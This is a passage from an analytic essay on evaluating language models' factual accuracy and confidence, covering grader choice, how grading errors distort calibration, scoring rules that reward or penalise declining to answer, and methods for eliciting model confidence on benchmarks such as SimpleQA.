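In an example from *The Illusion of Progress*, the reply "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" scores only 0.15 against the stored answer "1813". But "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the stored answer "24 episodes" and passes. PopQA's rule would accept the first reply and reject the second. Both methods would reject "elevation" when the stored answer is "relief", though the two words mean much the same on a topographic map.

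In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered about 11,600 questions from three older datasets, which did not include PopQA. The researchers graded the answers once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o mini, which read the stored answer. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, Mistral scored 7.8% with ROUGE-L and 39.0% with GPT-4o mini.

Three people then checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The published rates imply that 70 were wrong or refusals and 130 were right:

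| Grader | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67 of 70 | 24 of 130 | 86.5% |
| ROUGE-L | 67 of 70 | 100 of 130 | 48.5% |

The researchers oversampled answers on which the two graders disagreed, so these figures don't show how accurate either grader would be on ordinary answers. When the graders disagreed, people usually agreed with GPT-4o mini. However, it still rejected 24 correct answers.

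The choice of grader also changed how well the detectors seemed to work. One detector uses perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the words of its own answer. For Mistral on NQ-Open, this detector's AUROC was 0.852 when ROUGE-L graded the answers but only 0.584 when GPT-4o mini did. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a fall of 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower value; relative to the higher value, the fall is 31.5%. Chance is 0.5, so the detector lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

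That was the largest fall among the six main detectors. Across two models and three datasets, AUROC fell in 28 of 36 comparisons and rose in the other eight. The average for perplexity on Llama rose slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, was more stable, though it fell from 0.836 to 0.729 for Mistral on NQ-Open.

### Answer length as a predictor

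Much of the detectors' apparent success came from answer length. On NQ-Open, a detector that assumed Mistral's longer answers were more likely to be wrong had an AUROC of 0.934 with ROUGE-L as the grader, higher than any of the six main detectors. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, its AUROC fell to 0.634. In a separate test, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times raised AUROC with ROUGE-L from 0.852 to 0.964.

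Length does have some predictive value with a better grader. When the models first saw five examples of short answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral and 0.721 for Llama. Semantic entropy scored 0.732 for Mistral and 0.773 for Llama. For Mistral, average length was better than perplexity, which scored 0.635.

Answer length may signal errors only when the model can choose how much to write. Under a prompt for concise answers, wrong answers averaged 66 characters and right ones 30. Under a prompt for long answers, both averaged 197 characters, so average length no longer distinguished them. Accuracy also fell from 69.7% to 60.4%. *The Illusion of Progress* interprets this drop as evidence that writing more causes factual errors, but a longer answer also gives the grader more to object to.

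Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain why length is misleading. Some confidence measures multiply the probabilities of the words in an answer, so longer answers get lower confidence. ROUGE-L also gives longer answers lower scores. The two can then agree because both depend on length, even when neither reflects whether the answer is correct.

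Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of grading with human judgements of 450 answers. Model graders agreed best with people, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that only requires every word of the stored answer to appear in order. This version is close to PopQA's rule and does not penalise long answers, but a model can pass by listing several answers. PopQA's rule is therefore probably better than ordinary ROUGE-L for studying confidence, as long as researchers check for lists of guesses.

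### How grading errors distort calibration

Random grading errors harm AUROC less than errors related to confidence. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, its true AUROC is 0.80, and the grader gives the wrong grade to a random 5% of answers. The expected AUROC falls to 0.77. Santilli and colleagues point out that random errors move every method's AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method.

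Calibration is more fragile. If $a$ is the true accuracy of a group of answers, $f$ the share of right answers that the grader fails and $e$ the share of wrong answers that it passes, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)e$$

The table applies this to a perfectly calibrated model when $f$ and $e$ are both 5%:

| Confidence and true accuracy | Measured accuracy | How the model looks |
|---|---|---|
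| 98% | 93.2% | Overconfident by 4.8 points |
| 50% | 50.0% | Calibrated |
| 5% | 9.5% | Underconfident by 4.5 points |

Faulty stored answers can distort measured calibration more if they are concentrated among the questions a model is most confident about. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to 1,000 SimpleQA answers that are all true, and each of the test's estimated 130 faulty questions causes a right answer to be marked wrong. If the faulty questions are spread evenly over the test, measured accuracy on these 1,000 answers is 97%. If all 130 are in this group, measured accuracy is 87%, and the model looks overconfident by 12 points.

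The second case is extreme. Many faulty questions are ambiguous or have conflicting sources, which may lower a model's confidence, and a model may still happen to give the stored answer. But some concentration is plausible, because a strong model may know the true answer well.

A better grader can't fix a false stored answer. According to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), an ideal model grader judges by the stored answer even when that answer conflicts with its own knowledge. A grader that relied on its own knowledge instead might accept some true replies that the stored answer contradicts, but the score would then depend on the grader's knowledge. Removing the stored answers would not solve the problem either. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* reports that graders without them tend to accept too many wrong replies.

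Grading errors can also lead researchers to choose a worse method of correcting confidence. In the hypothetical case above, one method might leave the model's confidence at 99% and another might reduce it to 87%. The second would get the better Brier score on the faulty grades, although the first is much closer to the truth. Averaging several graders' verdicts does not help if they all reject the same right answers.

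### What to check by hand

Santilli and colleagues recommend comparing a model grader with human judgements before using it on a new task. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a person checked 50 replies per model for each type of question and agreed with the grader on 98.0% of replies to questions with a single answer. Fifty replies can reveal a badly broken grader, but they are too few to rule out a small bias. If a person finds no grading mistakes in $n$ randomly chosen replies, the grader's true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, which is 6% for 50 replies, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300.

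A random sample of all replies may also contain few of the ones that matter most for calibration. A better plan is to divide the replies by confidence and grade, and sample each group separately. For a study that wants to detect overconfidence of a few points, these numbers are reasonable:

| Replies | How many to read | Main mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 90% or more, graded incorrect | All, or 300 if there are more | Paraphrases and faulty stored answers |
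| Confidence of 90% or more, graded correct | 300 | Accidental matches and false stored answers |
| Lower confidence, graded correct | 100 | Lists of guesses |
| Lower confidence, graded incorrect | 100 | Paraphrases and approximate numbers |
| Graded "not attempted" | 100 | Replies that do give an answer |

Researchers should check accepted replies as well as rejected ones, because regrading only the rejected ones can only raise the measured accuracy. To estimate the grader's overall error rate, they also need to weight each group's error rate by its share of all replies.

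The readers should not see the model's confidence or the automatic grade. For each reply, they should judge separately whether it matches the stored answer and whether reliable sources support the stored answer. Evaluators should improve the grading instructions when a reader and the grader disagree, and correct or delete any question whose stored answer is false. They should apply either change to every model in the comparison.

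With little extra reading, researchers can also grade the same replies several times and count how many verdicts change. According to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), most earlier work ignores this source of error. Another quick check is to compare the grader's error rates on short and long replies in the hand-checked sample. If the grader rejects correct answers more often when they are long, a confidence measure that gives longer replies lower scores will look better than it is.

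## Scoring a model that declines to answer

A grader sorts the replies to SimpleQA into "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", but researchers still have to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Every formula that combines the three counts into one score includes that decision, even when nobody states it. The formula also determines how sure a model must be before a guess improves its score, so it can affect how often developers' models guess.

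### Four ways to combine the counts

Let $c$ be the number of correct answers, $i$ the number of incorrect ones and $n$ the number of questions the model declined. Wei and colleagues begin with two shares:

$$\text{overall correct} = \frac{c}{c+i+n} \qquad \text{correct given attempted} = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

A model can raise its score on either SimpleQA metric, overall correct or correct given attempted, without learning anything. Guessing on a question it would otherwise have declined never lowers overall correct, which is plain accuracy. A model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 4,325 would score 100% on correct given attempted.

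The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two shares, which simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}$$

A wrong answer adds 2 to the denominator of SimpleQA's F-score and a declined question adds 1, so both lower the score, but a wrong answer lowers it more. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of the questions it attempts can match that score by answering only about 18.5% of all questions correctly.

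Wei and colleagues also describe a penalty score, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and $-p$ for a wrong answer:

$$S = \frac{c - p\,i}{c+i+n}$$

With $p = 0$ this is plain accuracy. The drawback is that the choice of $p$ is somewhat arbitrary, as Wei and colleagues admit.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a model has a chance $q$ of being right on a question that it could decline. Under the penalty score, a guess earns $q - p(1-q)$ on average and declining earns 0. A guess therefore pays when

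$$q > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | A guess pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The F-score has a break-even point too, but it depends on the model's current score. Write $D$ for the denominator $2c+2i+n$. A guess turns a declined question into a right or wrong answer, and $D$ rises by 1 in both cases. The numerator rises by $2q$ on average. The guess therefore pays when

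$$\frac{2c+2q}{D+1} > \frac{2c}{D} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{c}{D} = \frac{F}{2}$$

A model with an F-score of 40% gains by guessing whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues state only a weaker condition, credited to the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai, that a guess with a better than even chance always helps. This is true because the threshold for guessing is half the model's F-score, so it is never above 50%. But for every model in their results, guessing also raises the F-score when the model is only 30% or 40% sure, and readers could infer the opposite from the weaker condition.

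Guessing can raise a model's F-score on SimpleQA even when few users would consider the result an improvement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F-score of 35.0% in 2024. If it had guessed on all the questions it declined and got a fifth of them right, its F-score would have risen to 35.9%, but its wrong answers would have risen from 36.1% to 64.1% of all questions.

Setting the two break-even points equal gives the penalty that the F-score implicitly applies to a wrong answer, $p = F/(2-F)$. This is 0.25 for a model with an F-score of 40% and about 0.05 for one with an F-score of 10%. The F-score therefore penalises wrong guesses least for the weakest models, which have the most questions they don't know the answer to.

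### The 2024 results with different penalties

The shares that Wei and colleagues published are enough to calculate the penalty score for any $p$. The table below gives the scores in points per 100 questions, and its last row shows an imaginary model that declines every question.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | F-score | $p = 0.25$ | $p = 1$ | $p = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8% | 30.7 | −5.4 | −390.2 |
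| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4% | 23.0 | −22.6 | −509.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 19.9 | −7.2 | −296.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 29.3% | 14.3 | −13.4 | −308.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.6% | −14.0 | −81.9 | −805.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2% | 0.2 | −14.5 | −171.3 |
| Declines everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

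GPT-4o beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the F-score, but loses to it once the penalty is large enough. The two are level when

$$38.2 - 60.8p = 28.9 - 36.1p$$

which gives $p \approx 0.38$. GPT-4o attempted 34 more questions per 100 than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and ended up with 9.3 more right answers and 24.7 more wrong ones. In effect, its extra answers were right 27% of the time. They are worth having for someone who would accept an answer with a 27% chance of being right, and harmful for someone who wouldn't.

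GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, the two smallest models in the table, have nearly the same F-score, but GPT-4o mini gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Readers can see that difference only if the F-score is published with the shares of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and not attempted.

A heavy penalty causes a different problem. At $p = 1$, Claude 3 Haiku scores higher than GPT-4o, although it answered only 5.1% of the questions correctly, and the imaginary model that declines every question beats all six real models. At $p = 9$, Haiku scores highest of the six. A penalty that large could be right for questions about drug doses, but for trivia it mostly rewards declining to answer.

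### Stating the penalty in the question

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring by accuracy alone is one reason models still make things up. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Their argument starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The probability that the model assigns to a statement can be used to test whether the statement is valid. This test works badly for a stranger's birthday, because no pattern separates the true date from the 364 false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice this test's error rate. For facts without a pattern, the rate of false statements is therefore at least roughly the share of the facts in the training data that appear there exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at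 least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every date in its training data is true.

The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigns to texts roughly match how often such texts occur in the training data. SimpleQA uses the term in a different sense. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" may be badly calibrated in the proof's sense and still attach accurate confidence to its answers.

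Later training could teach the model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because most benchmarks reward guessing. When a benchmark measures only accuracy, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. In their example, two models know the same facts, and the one that always guesses gets higher accuracy than the one that admits when it is unsure. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score replies from 1 to 10, but even there an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair reply that contains a hallucination. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they doubt that a few extra hallucination tests can change what developers aim for.

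"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The 2025 version mistakenly gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which the later version corrects.) The paper recommends that established benchmarks, including programming tests, adopt this scoring.

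The proposal differs from an ordinary penalty because the prompt states how much a wrong answer will lose. The right penalty depends on the use, and developers are unlikely to agree on one. Without that statement, a model that often declines will do best under a high penalty, and one that rarely declines will do best under a low penalty. With it, a single model can do best under every penalty by adjusting how often it declines. Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, usually say so in the instructions for the same reason.

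OpenAI's own results show that accuracy doesn't distinguish declining to answer from answering wrongly. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Incentives Drive AI Hallucinations, Calls for Scoreboard Overhaul* reports that a GPT-5 model declined 52% of the questions in one test and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. These figures imply that the GPT-5 model was right on 22% and o4-mini on 24%. o4-mini is therefore two percentage points more accurate, but the GPT-5 model scores higher if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about 0.04.

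### Testing the proposal on SimpleQA

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, added an experiment with four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The experiment compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers after a simple consistency check. In the check, the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and declines if they don't.

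At first the prompt contained only the question. The paper reports accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1, and the difference between them gives the share of wrong answers, to within about a percentage point:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
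| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed at least a third of every model's wrong answers, and about two-thirds for three of the four models. It also lowered accuracy every time, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Calculated from the shares in the table, the F-score rises by about three points for GPT-5 and falls by about two for Grok 4. For both models, discarding answers raises the F-score only if less than about 25% of them were right, and the share was about 19% for GPT-5 and 29% for Grok 4.

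Kalai and colleagues then told the models how each answer would be scored. With a penalty of 1, this alone raised all four scores, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 and from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5. The consistency check raised them further. It also raised accuracy slightly when the prompt stated that mistakes carried no penalty, but in that case the researchers had changed the check so that the model picked the better of two disagreeing answers instead of declining. The accuracy gain therefore comes from the second attempt and doesn't show that declining is compatible with high accuracy.

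With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. With a penalty of 3, a model that answers only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right should score above zero. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Kalai and colleagues reasonably call this overconfidence.

The *Nature* paper also gives reasons for leaving the penalty unstated. People seldom attach a confidence threshold to their questions, so a test that includes one is less like ordinary use. A good assistant should also work out for itself that a mistake about the load limit of a lift matters more than a mistake about an acronym, and a test that states the penalty for each error can't measure that. These are good reasons to keep some tests without a stated penalty, but they don't justify scoring by accuracy, which gives no credit for declining to answer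 whether or not the penalty is stated.

### Subtracting wrong answers

The company Artificial Analysis applied the same penalty to every model. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-book test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

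The grader has a fourth grade for answers that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the stored answer is 24.8. With $m$ for the number of these partly correct answers, the main score is

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+m+i+n}$$

This is the penalty score with $p = 1$, so a guess pays above 50%. A partly correct answer earns 0, the same as declining. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right:

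$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{m+i+n}$$

They argue that the index reflects how useful a model is in practice, because a wrong answer does harm and "I don't know" does not. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The table includes some of those results and some from 2026. Values marked "about" are calculated from the other two numbers in the row.

| Model | Reported by | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
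|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Jackson and colleagues, 2025 | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Jackson and colleagues, 2025 | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Jackson and colleagues, 2025 | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Artificial Analysis, April 2026 | 57% | about 86% | 20 |
| Command A+ | Kili Technology, 2026 | 9% | 14% | about −4 |

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis's results page, *AA-Omniscience*, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with an index of 33, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but came third because it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined very few.

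The ranking also depends on the penalty here. Claude Haiku 4.5 beat GPT-5 at launch, although GPT-5 knew more than twice as many answers. GPT-5 would have scored higher with any penalty below about 0.83. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty is harsh and that a model that declined every question would have come fourth. They suggest that a later version might subtract only half a point, which would lower the break-even point from 50% to 33%. A model that declines everything would still score 0, but more real models would score above it.

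The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Because it excludes the questions the model got right, it can differ widely from the share of the model's answers that are wrong. GPT-5.5's rate is 86%, but only about 40% of the answers it gave were wrong. Kili Technology's *Kimi K3's Benchmarks and Hallucinations* gives a rate of 14% for Cohere's Command A+, but points out that a model can get a low rate by refusing most questions. Command A+ was right on 9% of the questions and wrong on about 13%, so more of its answers were wrong than right.

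The hallucination rate can even rise when a model learns something. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 40% (20 of the 50 questions it didn't get right). If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but the rate rises to 67% (20 of 30).

### Telling models to guess

Epoch AI wanted models to guess on SimpleQA Verified rather than decline to answer. Since 27 August 2026, it has followed each question with a short instruction to give a single best guess, because mistakes carry no penalty. The instruction begins "This is a guessing game, not a test". Epoch AI chose the wording with Generality Labs after trying nine instructions, and the question alone, on 12 models.

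When Epoch AI asked only the question, refusal rates (the share of questions that a model declines) varied widely:

| Model | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% |

Epoch AI reports plain accuracy, which gives no credit for refusals, so Claude Haiku 4.5 could not have scored more than 18% however many of the answers it knew. Comparing its score with Gemini 3.1 Pro's would have measured willingness to answer at least as much as knowledge. Among the models that Epoch AI retested with the new instruction, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%.

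Haas and colleagues kept the F-score as the main result of SimpleQA Verified, while Epoch AI prefers accuracy because it is easier to interpret. The choice makes little difference for a model that declines fewer than 1% of the questions, because the two scores then differ by less than half a percentage point.

The *Nature* experiment supports Epoch AI's approach. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of SimpleQA right when it was given only the questions and 46% when the prompt told it to make its best guess. The other three models gained at most one percentage point. Opus 4.5 had declined about 33% of the questions at first, so if its other answers stayed the same, it got about 27% of the declined questions right. Luck would seldom produce the right name or date in a free-text answer, so the model must have had at least partial knowledge that its ordinary score didn't include.

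The drawback is that the new scores don't measure caution. A model that would normally admit ignorance and one that would normally invent an answer now both guess, so they get the same score if they know the same facts. For example, if Opus 4.5 answered every question when told to guess, it was right on 46% and wrong on 54%. Its score with a penalty of 1 would then have fallen from 0.07 to −0.08, even though its accuracy rose by nine points.

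Epoch AI's instruction is therefore the best of these choices for finding out what a model can recall, and the worst for predicting how often it will mislead a user. To predict that, researchers should use a prompt close to what users write and publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, so that readers can apply the penalty that suits them. Whether accuracy-only tests encourage guessing depends on which scores developers try to improve. Kalai and colleagues argue convincingly that accuracy gives the wrong incentive, but the SimpleQA experiment does not show how a developer would respond to a different score.

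### Why a refusal rate does not measure calibration

A refusal rate measures how often a model's confidence falls below the threshold for answering, but not whether that confidence is accurate when the model answers or declines. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, points out that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. But a model that abstains more often may be no better at telling which of its answers are right.

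The invented model used earlier to explain calibration makes this clearer. Of its 100 answers, 50 had 90% confidence, 30 had 60% and 20 had 20%. The corrected version replaced these levels with the shares that were right, which were 60%, 50% and 20%. Suppose both versions now follow a stated penalty exactly, answering only when their confidence is above the break-even point:

| Penalty | Answer above | Original: right, wrong, declined | Score | Corrected: right, wrong, declined | Score |
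|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | 45, 35, 20 | 33.3 | 45, 35, 20 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 45, 35, 20 | 10 | 30, 20, 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 75% | 30, 20, 50 | −30 | 0, 0, 100 | 0 |

The overconfidence of one of the two versions shows up only when scores are compared across several thresholds. With a penalty of 1/3, the two versions decline the same questions and get the same score, although one is perfectly calibrated and the other is overconfident by 18 points. With a penalty of 3, the overconfident version still gives the answers it is "90%" sure of, and loses 30 points because only 60% of them are right.

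The perfectly calibrated model that gives 49% confidence to every answer is even harder to judge by its refusal rate, because raising the threshold from 25% to 50% takes it from answering every question to declining them all.

Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioural calibration" for a model's answering when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and declining when it is below. Researchers can test this by asking the same questions with several thresholds and comparing the shares of right and wrong answers. The negative scores of the four leading models with penalties of 3 and 9 come from such a test. The model never has to state its confidence as a number, but the test checks confidence only near the few thresholds in the prompts.

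Epoch AI found that prompts can greatly change a model's threshold for answering, and training presumably can too. In 2024, Claude 3 Haiku declined 75% of SimpleQA questions and GPT-4o mini declined 1%, though each got less than a tenth of all the questions right. Their developers had probably trained these small models to handle doubt differently. How often a model declines also depends on the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of SimpleQA Verified when the prompt did not mention declining, but no model at the launch of AA-Omniscience declined more than 58% of its questions, even though that prompt invited models to decline.

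Refusals are more informative when researchers also know what the model would have answered. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on about 55% of the SimpleQA questions it answered and, by the estimate above, would have been right on about 27% of those it declined, so it tended to decline questions it was less likely to get right. Researchers could make this comparison for any model by asking every question twice, once normally and once with an instruction to guess. This is a crude measure of discrimination because it divides the questions into only two groups. A numerical confidence for each answer would allow a finer one.

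## Obtaining a confidence and comparing it with accuracy

Researchers have four common ways to get a numerical confidence for each answer, and the choice can change how well calibrated a model appears. In OpenAI's experiments on SimpleQA, o1-preview was overconfident by one method and almost calibrated by another.

### Four ways to get a number

| Method | Access needed | Cost per question | Typical fault |
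|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence: ask for a percentage | The text of the reply | One reply, slightly longer | Most scores are high, round numbers |
| Answer frequency: ask repeatedly and count the commonest answer | The text of the replies | Usually 10 to 100 replies | A model can repeat the same mistake |
| Token probability: read the probabilities of the answer's words | The model's output probabilities | One reply | The number depends on wording and length |
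| P(True): ask the model whether its answer is true | Usually the output probabilities | One reply and a short second question | The model that made a mistake also judges it |

A tester can ask any chatbot to state its confidence in an answer. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) gives the example of a leading model that answered, with 93% confidence, that Geoffrey Hinton won the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award. The actual winner was Michio Sugeno.

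A model may give almost every answer a similar score. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), GPT-4o stated 99.5% confidence on average and was right 76.2% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.522, so its confidence was almost useless for finding mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash was just as overconfident, with 88.9% confidence and 65.5% accuracy, and the two models had nearly equal expected calibration errors (ECEs), 0.234 and 0.235. But Gemini's AUROC was 0.812.

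The timing of the request also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence given before a model reasons, which can be based only on the question, from confidence given afterwards, which can also be based on the reasoning and the answer.

Measuring confidence by answer frequency requires some randomness in the replies, because a model that always picks its most probable words gives nearly the same reply every time. If 80 of 100 replies name Sugeno, the confidence is 80%. Small samples make low confidence look higher than it is. A model that guesses a birthday at random has about a 0.3% chance of being right, but with ten samples the most common date always has a frequency of at least 10%.

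Sampling more answers doesn't help when a model has learned something false. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, call such answers "stably wrong". They sampled ten answers per question from Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, an older trivia set. When all ten were wrong, they were sometimes the same answer in different words and sometimes scattered guesses. Answer frequency would give high confidence in the first case and low confidence in the second. They also discuss "sampling accuracy", the share of samples that are right. This differs from answer frequency because a user can't calculate it without already knowing the correct answer.

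Token probabilities come from the way a model writes. It produces text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. The probability of a whole answer with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ is

$$P(\text{answer}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid \text{question}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

If "Michio" has a probability of 60% and "Sugeno" then has a probability of 95%, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 57%. But the model might also have written "Professor Sugeno", and the 57% doesn't include the probability of that reply. Longer answers get lower products, so some researchers take the $T$-th root of the product, which gives 75% here. This reduces the effect of length, but the result is no longer the probability of the answer.

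Many developers don't release token probabilities. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used stated confidence in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* because token probabilities are generally unavailable for the leading closed reasoning models. They also note that training on human preferences can make token probabilities less well calibrated. On PopQA, though, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

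For P(True), the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of "True". If the developer hides the probabilities, the researcher can ask several times and count how often the model replies "True". P(True) resembles HaluEval, except that the model judges an answer it wrote itself.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares three of these methods on questions from outside SimpleQA:

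| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUROC, ECE | Gemini 3.5 Flash: AUROC, ECE | Qwen3.5 397B: AUROC, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.785, 0.117 | 0.809, 0.076 | 0.814, 0.087 |
| Agreement among 10 samples | 0.810, 0.075 | 0.734, 0.086 | 0.786, 0.092 |
| P(True) | 0.697, 0.201 | – | 0.705, 0.124 |

Sampling did better than stated confidence only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the oldest of the three models. For the other two, it cost about ten times as much as stated confidence and gave slightly worse results. P(True) came last for both models with a P(True) result. These rankings may not hold on SimpleQA, but they show that a cheaper method can be as good as a more expensive one.

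Researchers who can inspect a model's internal activity can also train a small program, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether an answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a probe on forecasting questions. The probe's confidence matched accuracy more closely than the model's stated confidence did, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. It was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as both had an AUROC of about 0.76. Some of the probe's advantage may come from being trained on answers already marked right or wrong. Researchers could also use such answers to rescale the stated confidence.

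### SimpleQA's two experiments

Wei and colleagues measured stated confidence and answer frequency for OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini. To measure stated confidence, they asked each model the question and requested its "best guess" and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. The model had to give the answer first and then the score, in a fixed format that a program can read.

The researchers sorted the answers into 15 bins of equal width and plotted each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Each bin is about 6.7 percentage points wide, so answers at 95% and 100% share the top bin. Models that mostly give a few high scores leave few answers in the lower bins, so the accuracy plotted there can be unreliable.

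Accuracy tended to rise with stated confidence, but all four models were overconfident, with accuracy well below stated confidence. The larger models were better calibrated, with o1-preview ahead of o1-mini and GPT-4o ahead of GPT-4o mini. Wei and colleagues published these results as plots, without ECE values.

To measure answer frequency, the researchers asked the model each question 100 times with the same prompt. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 1, so the model drew each token in proportion to its probability. A program grouped identical answers, and the researchers kept the most common answer to each question. They sorted the questions by the frequency of that answer into 30 bins, each with the same number of questions.

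With all 4,326 questions, this takes 432,600 replies per model, and each bin holds about 144 questions. If half the answers in a bin are right, the margin of error on its accuracy is about 8 percentage points. Small departures from perfect calibration in the plot could therefore be due to chance.

Accuracy rose with answer frequency for every model. For o1-preview, accuracy and answer frequency were roughly equal, although its stated confidence was too high. This suggests that answer frequency was a better measure of its chance of being right than its stated confidence.

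That conclusion is less certain because the program treated answers as the same only if their text matched exactly. One SimpleQA question is when Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified gold, and the stored answer is October 23, 2018. Suppose that out of 100 replies, 45 give "October 23, 2018", 30 give "23 October 2018" and 25 give a wrong date. The model would have given the right date 75% of the time, but the recorded frequency would be 45%.

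Splitting answers like this lowers the measured confidence and can hide overconfidence. o1-preview's good result may therefore come partly from two errors that cancel out. Splitting can also change which answer the researchers grade. If two versions of the right date appeared 32 and 28 times and a wrong date appeared 40 times, the wrong date would count as the model's answer. The fixed format probably limited the problem by keeping most answers short, but grouping answers by meaning would show how large it was.

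The two plots also measure the accuracy of different answers. The first uses a single reply to each question, while the second uses the most common of 100 replies, which is often more accurate. Part of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from better answers rather than a better measure of confidence.

Both experiments also ask for a guess, even when a model would normally decline to answer. In the main SimpleQA test, o1-mini declined 28.5% of the questions. Its confidence in its guesses on those questions affects its measured calibration, though a user would rarely see such guesses. But asking for a guess makes the comparison between models fairer, because they all answer nearly the same questions.

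### Adding wrong options

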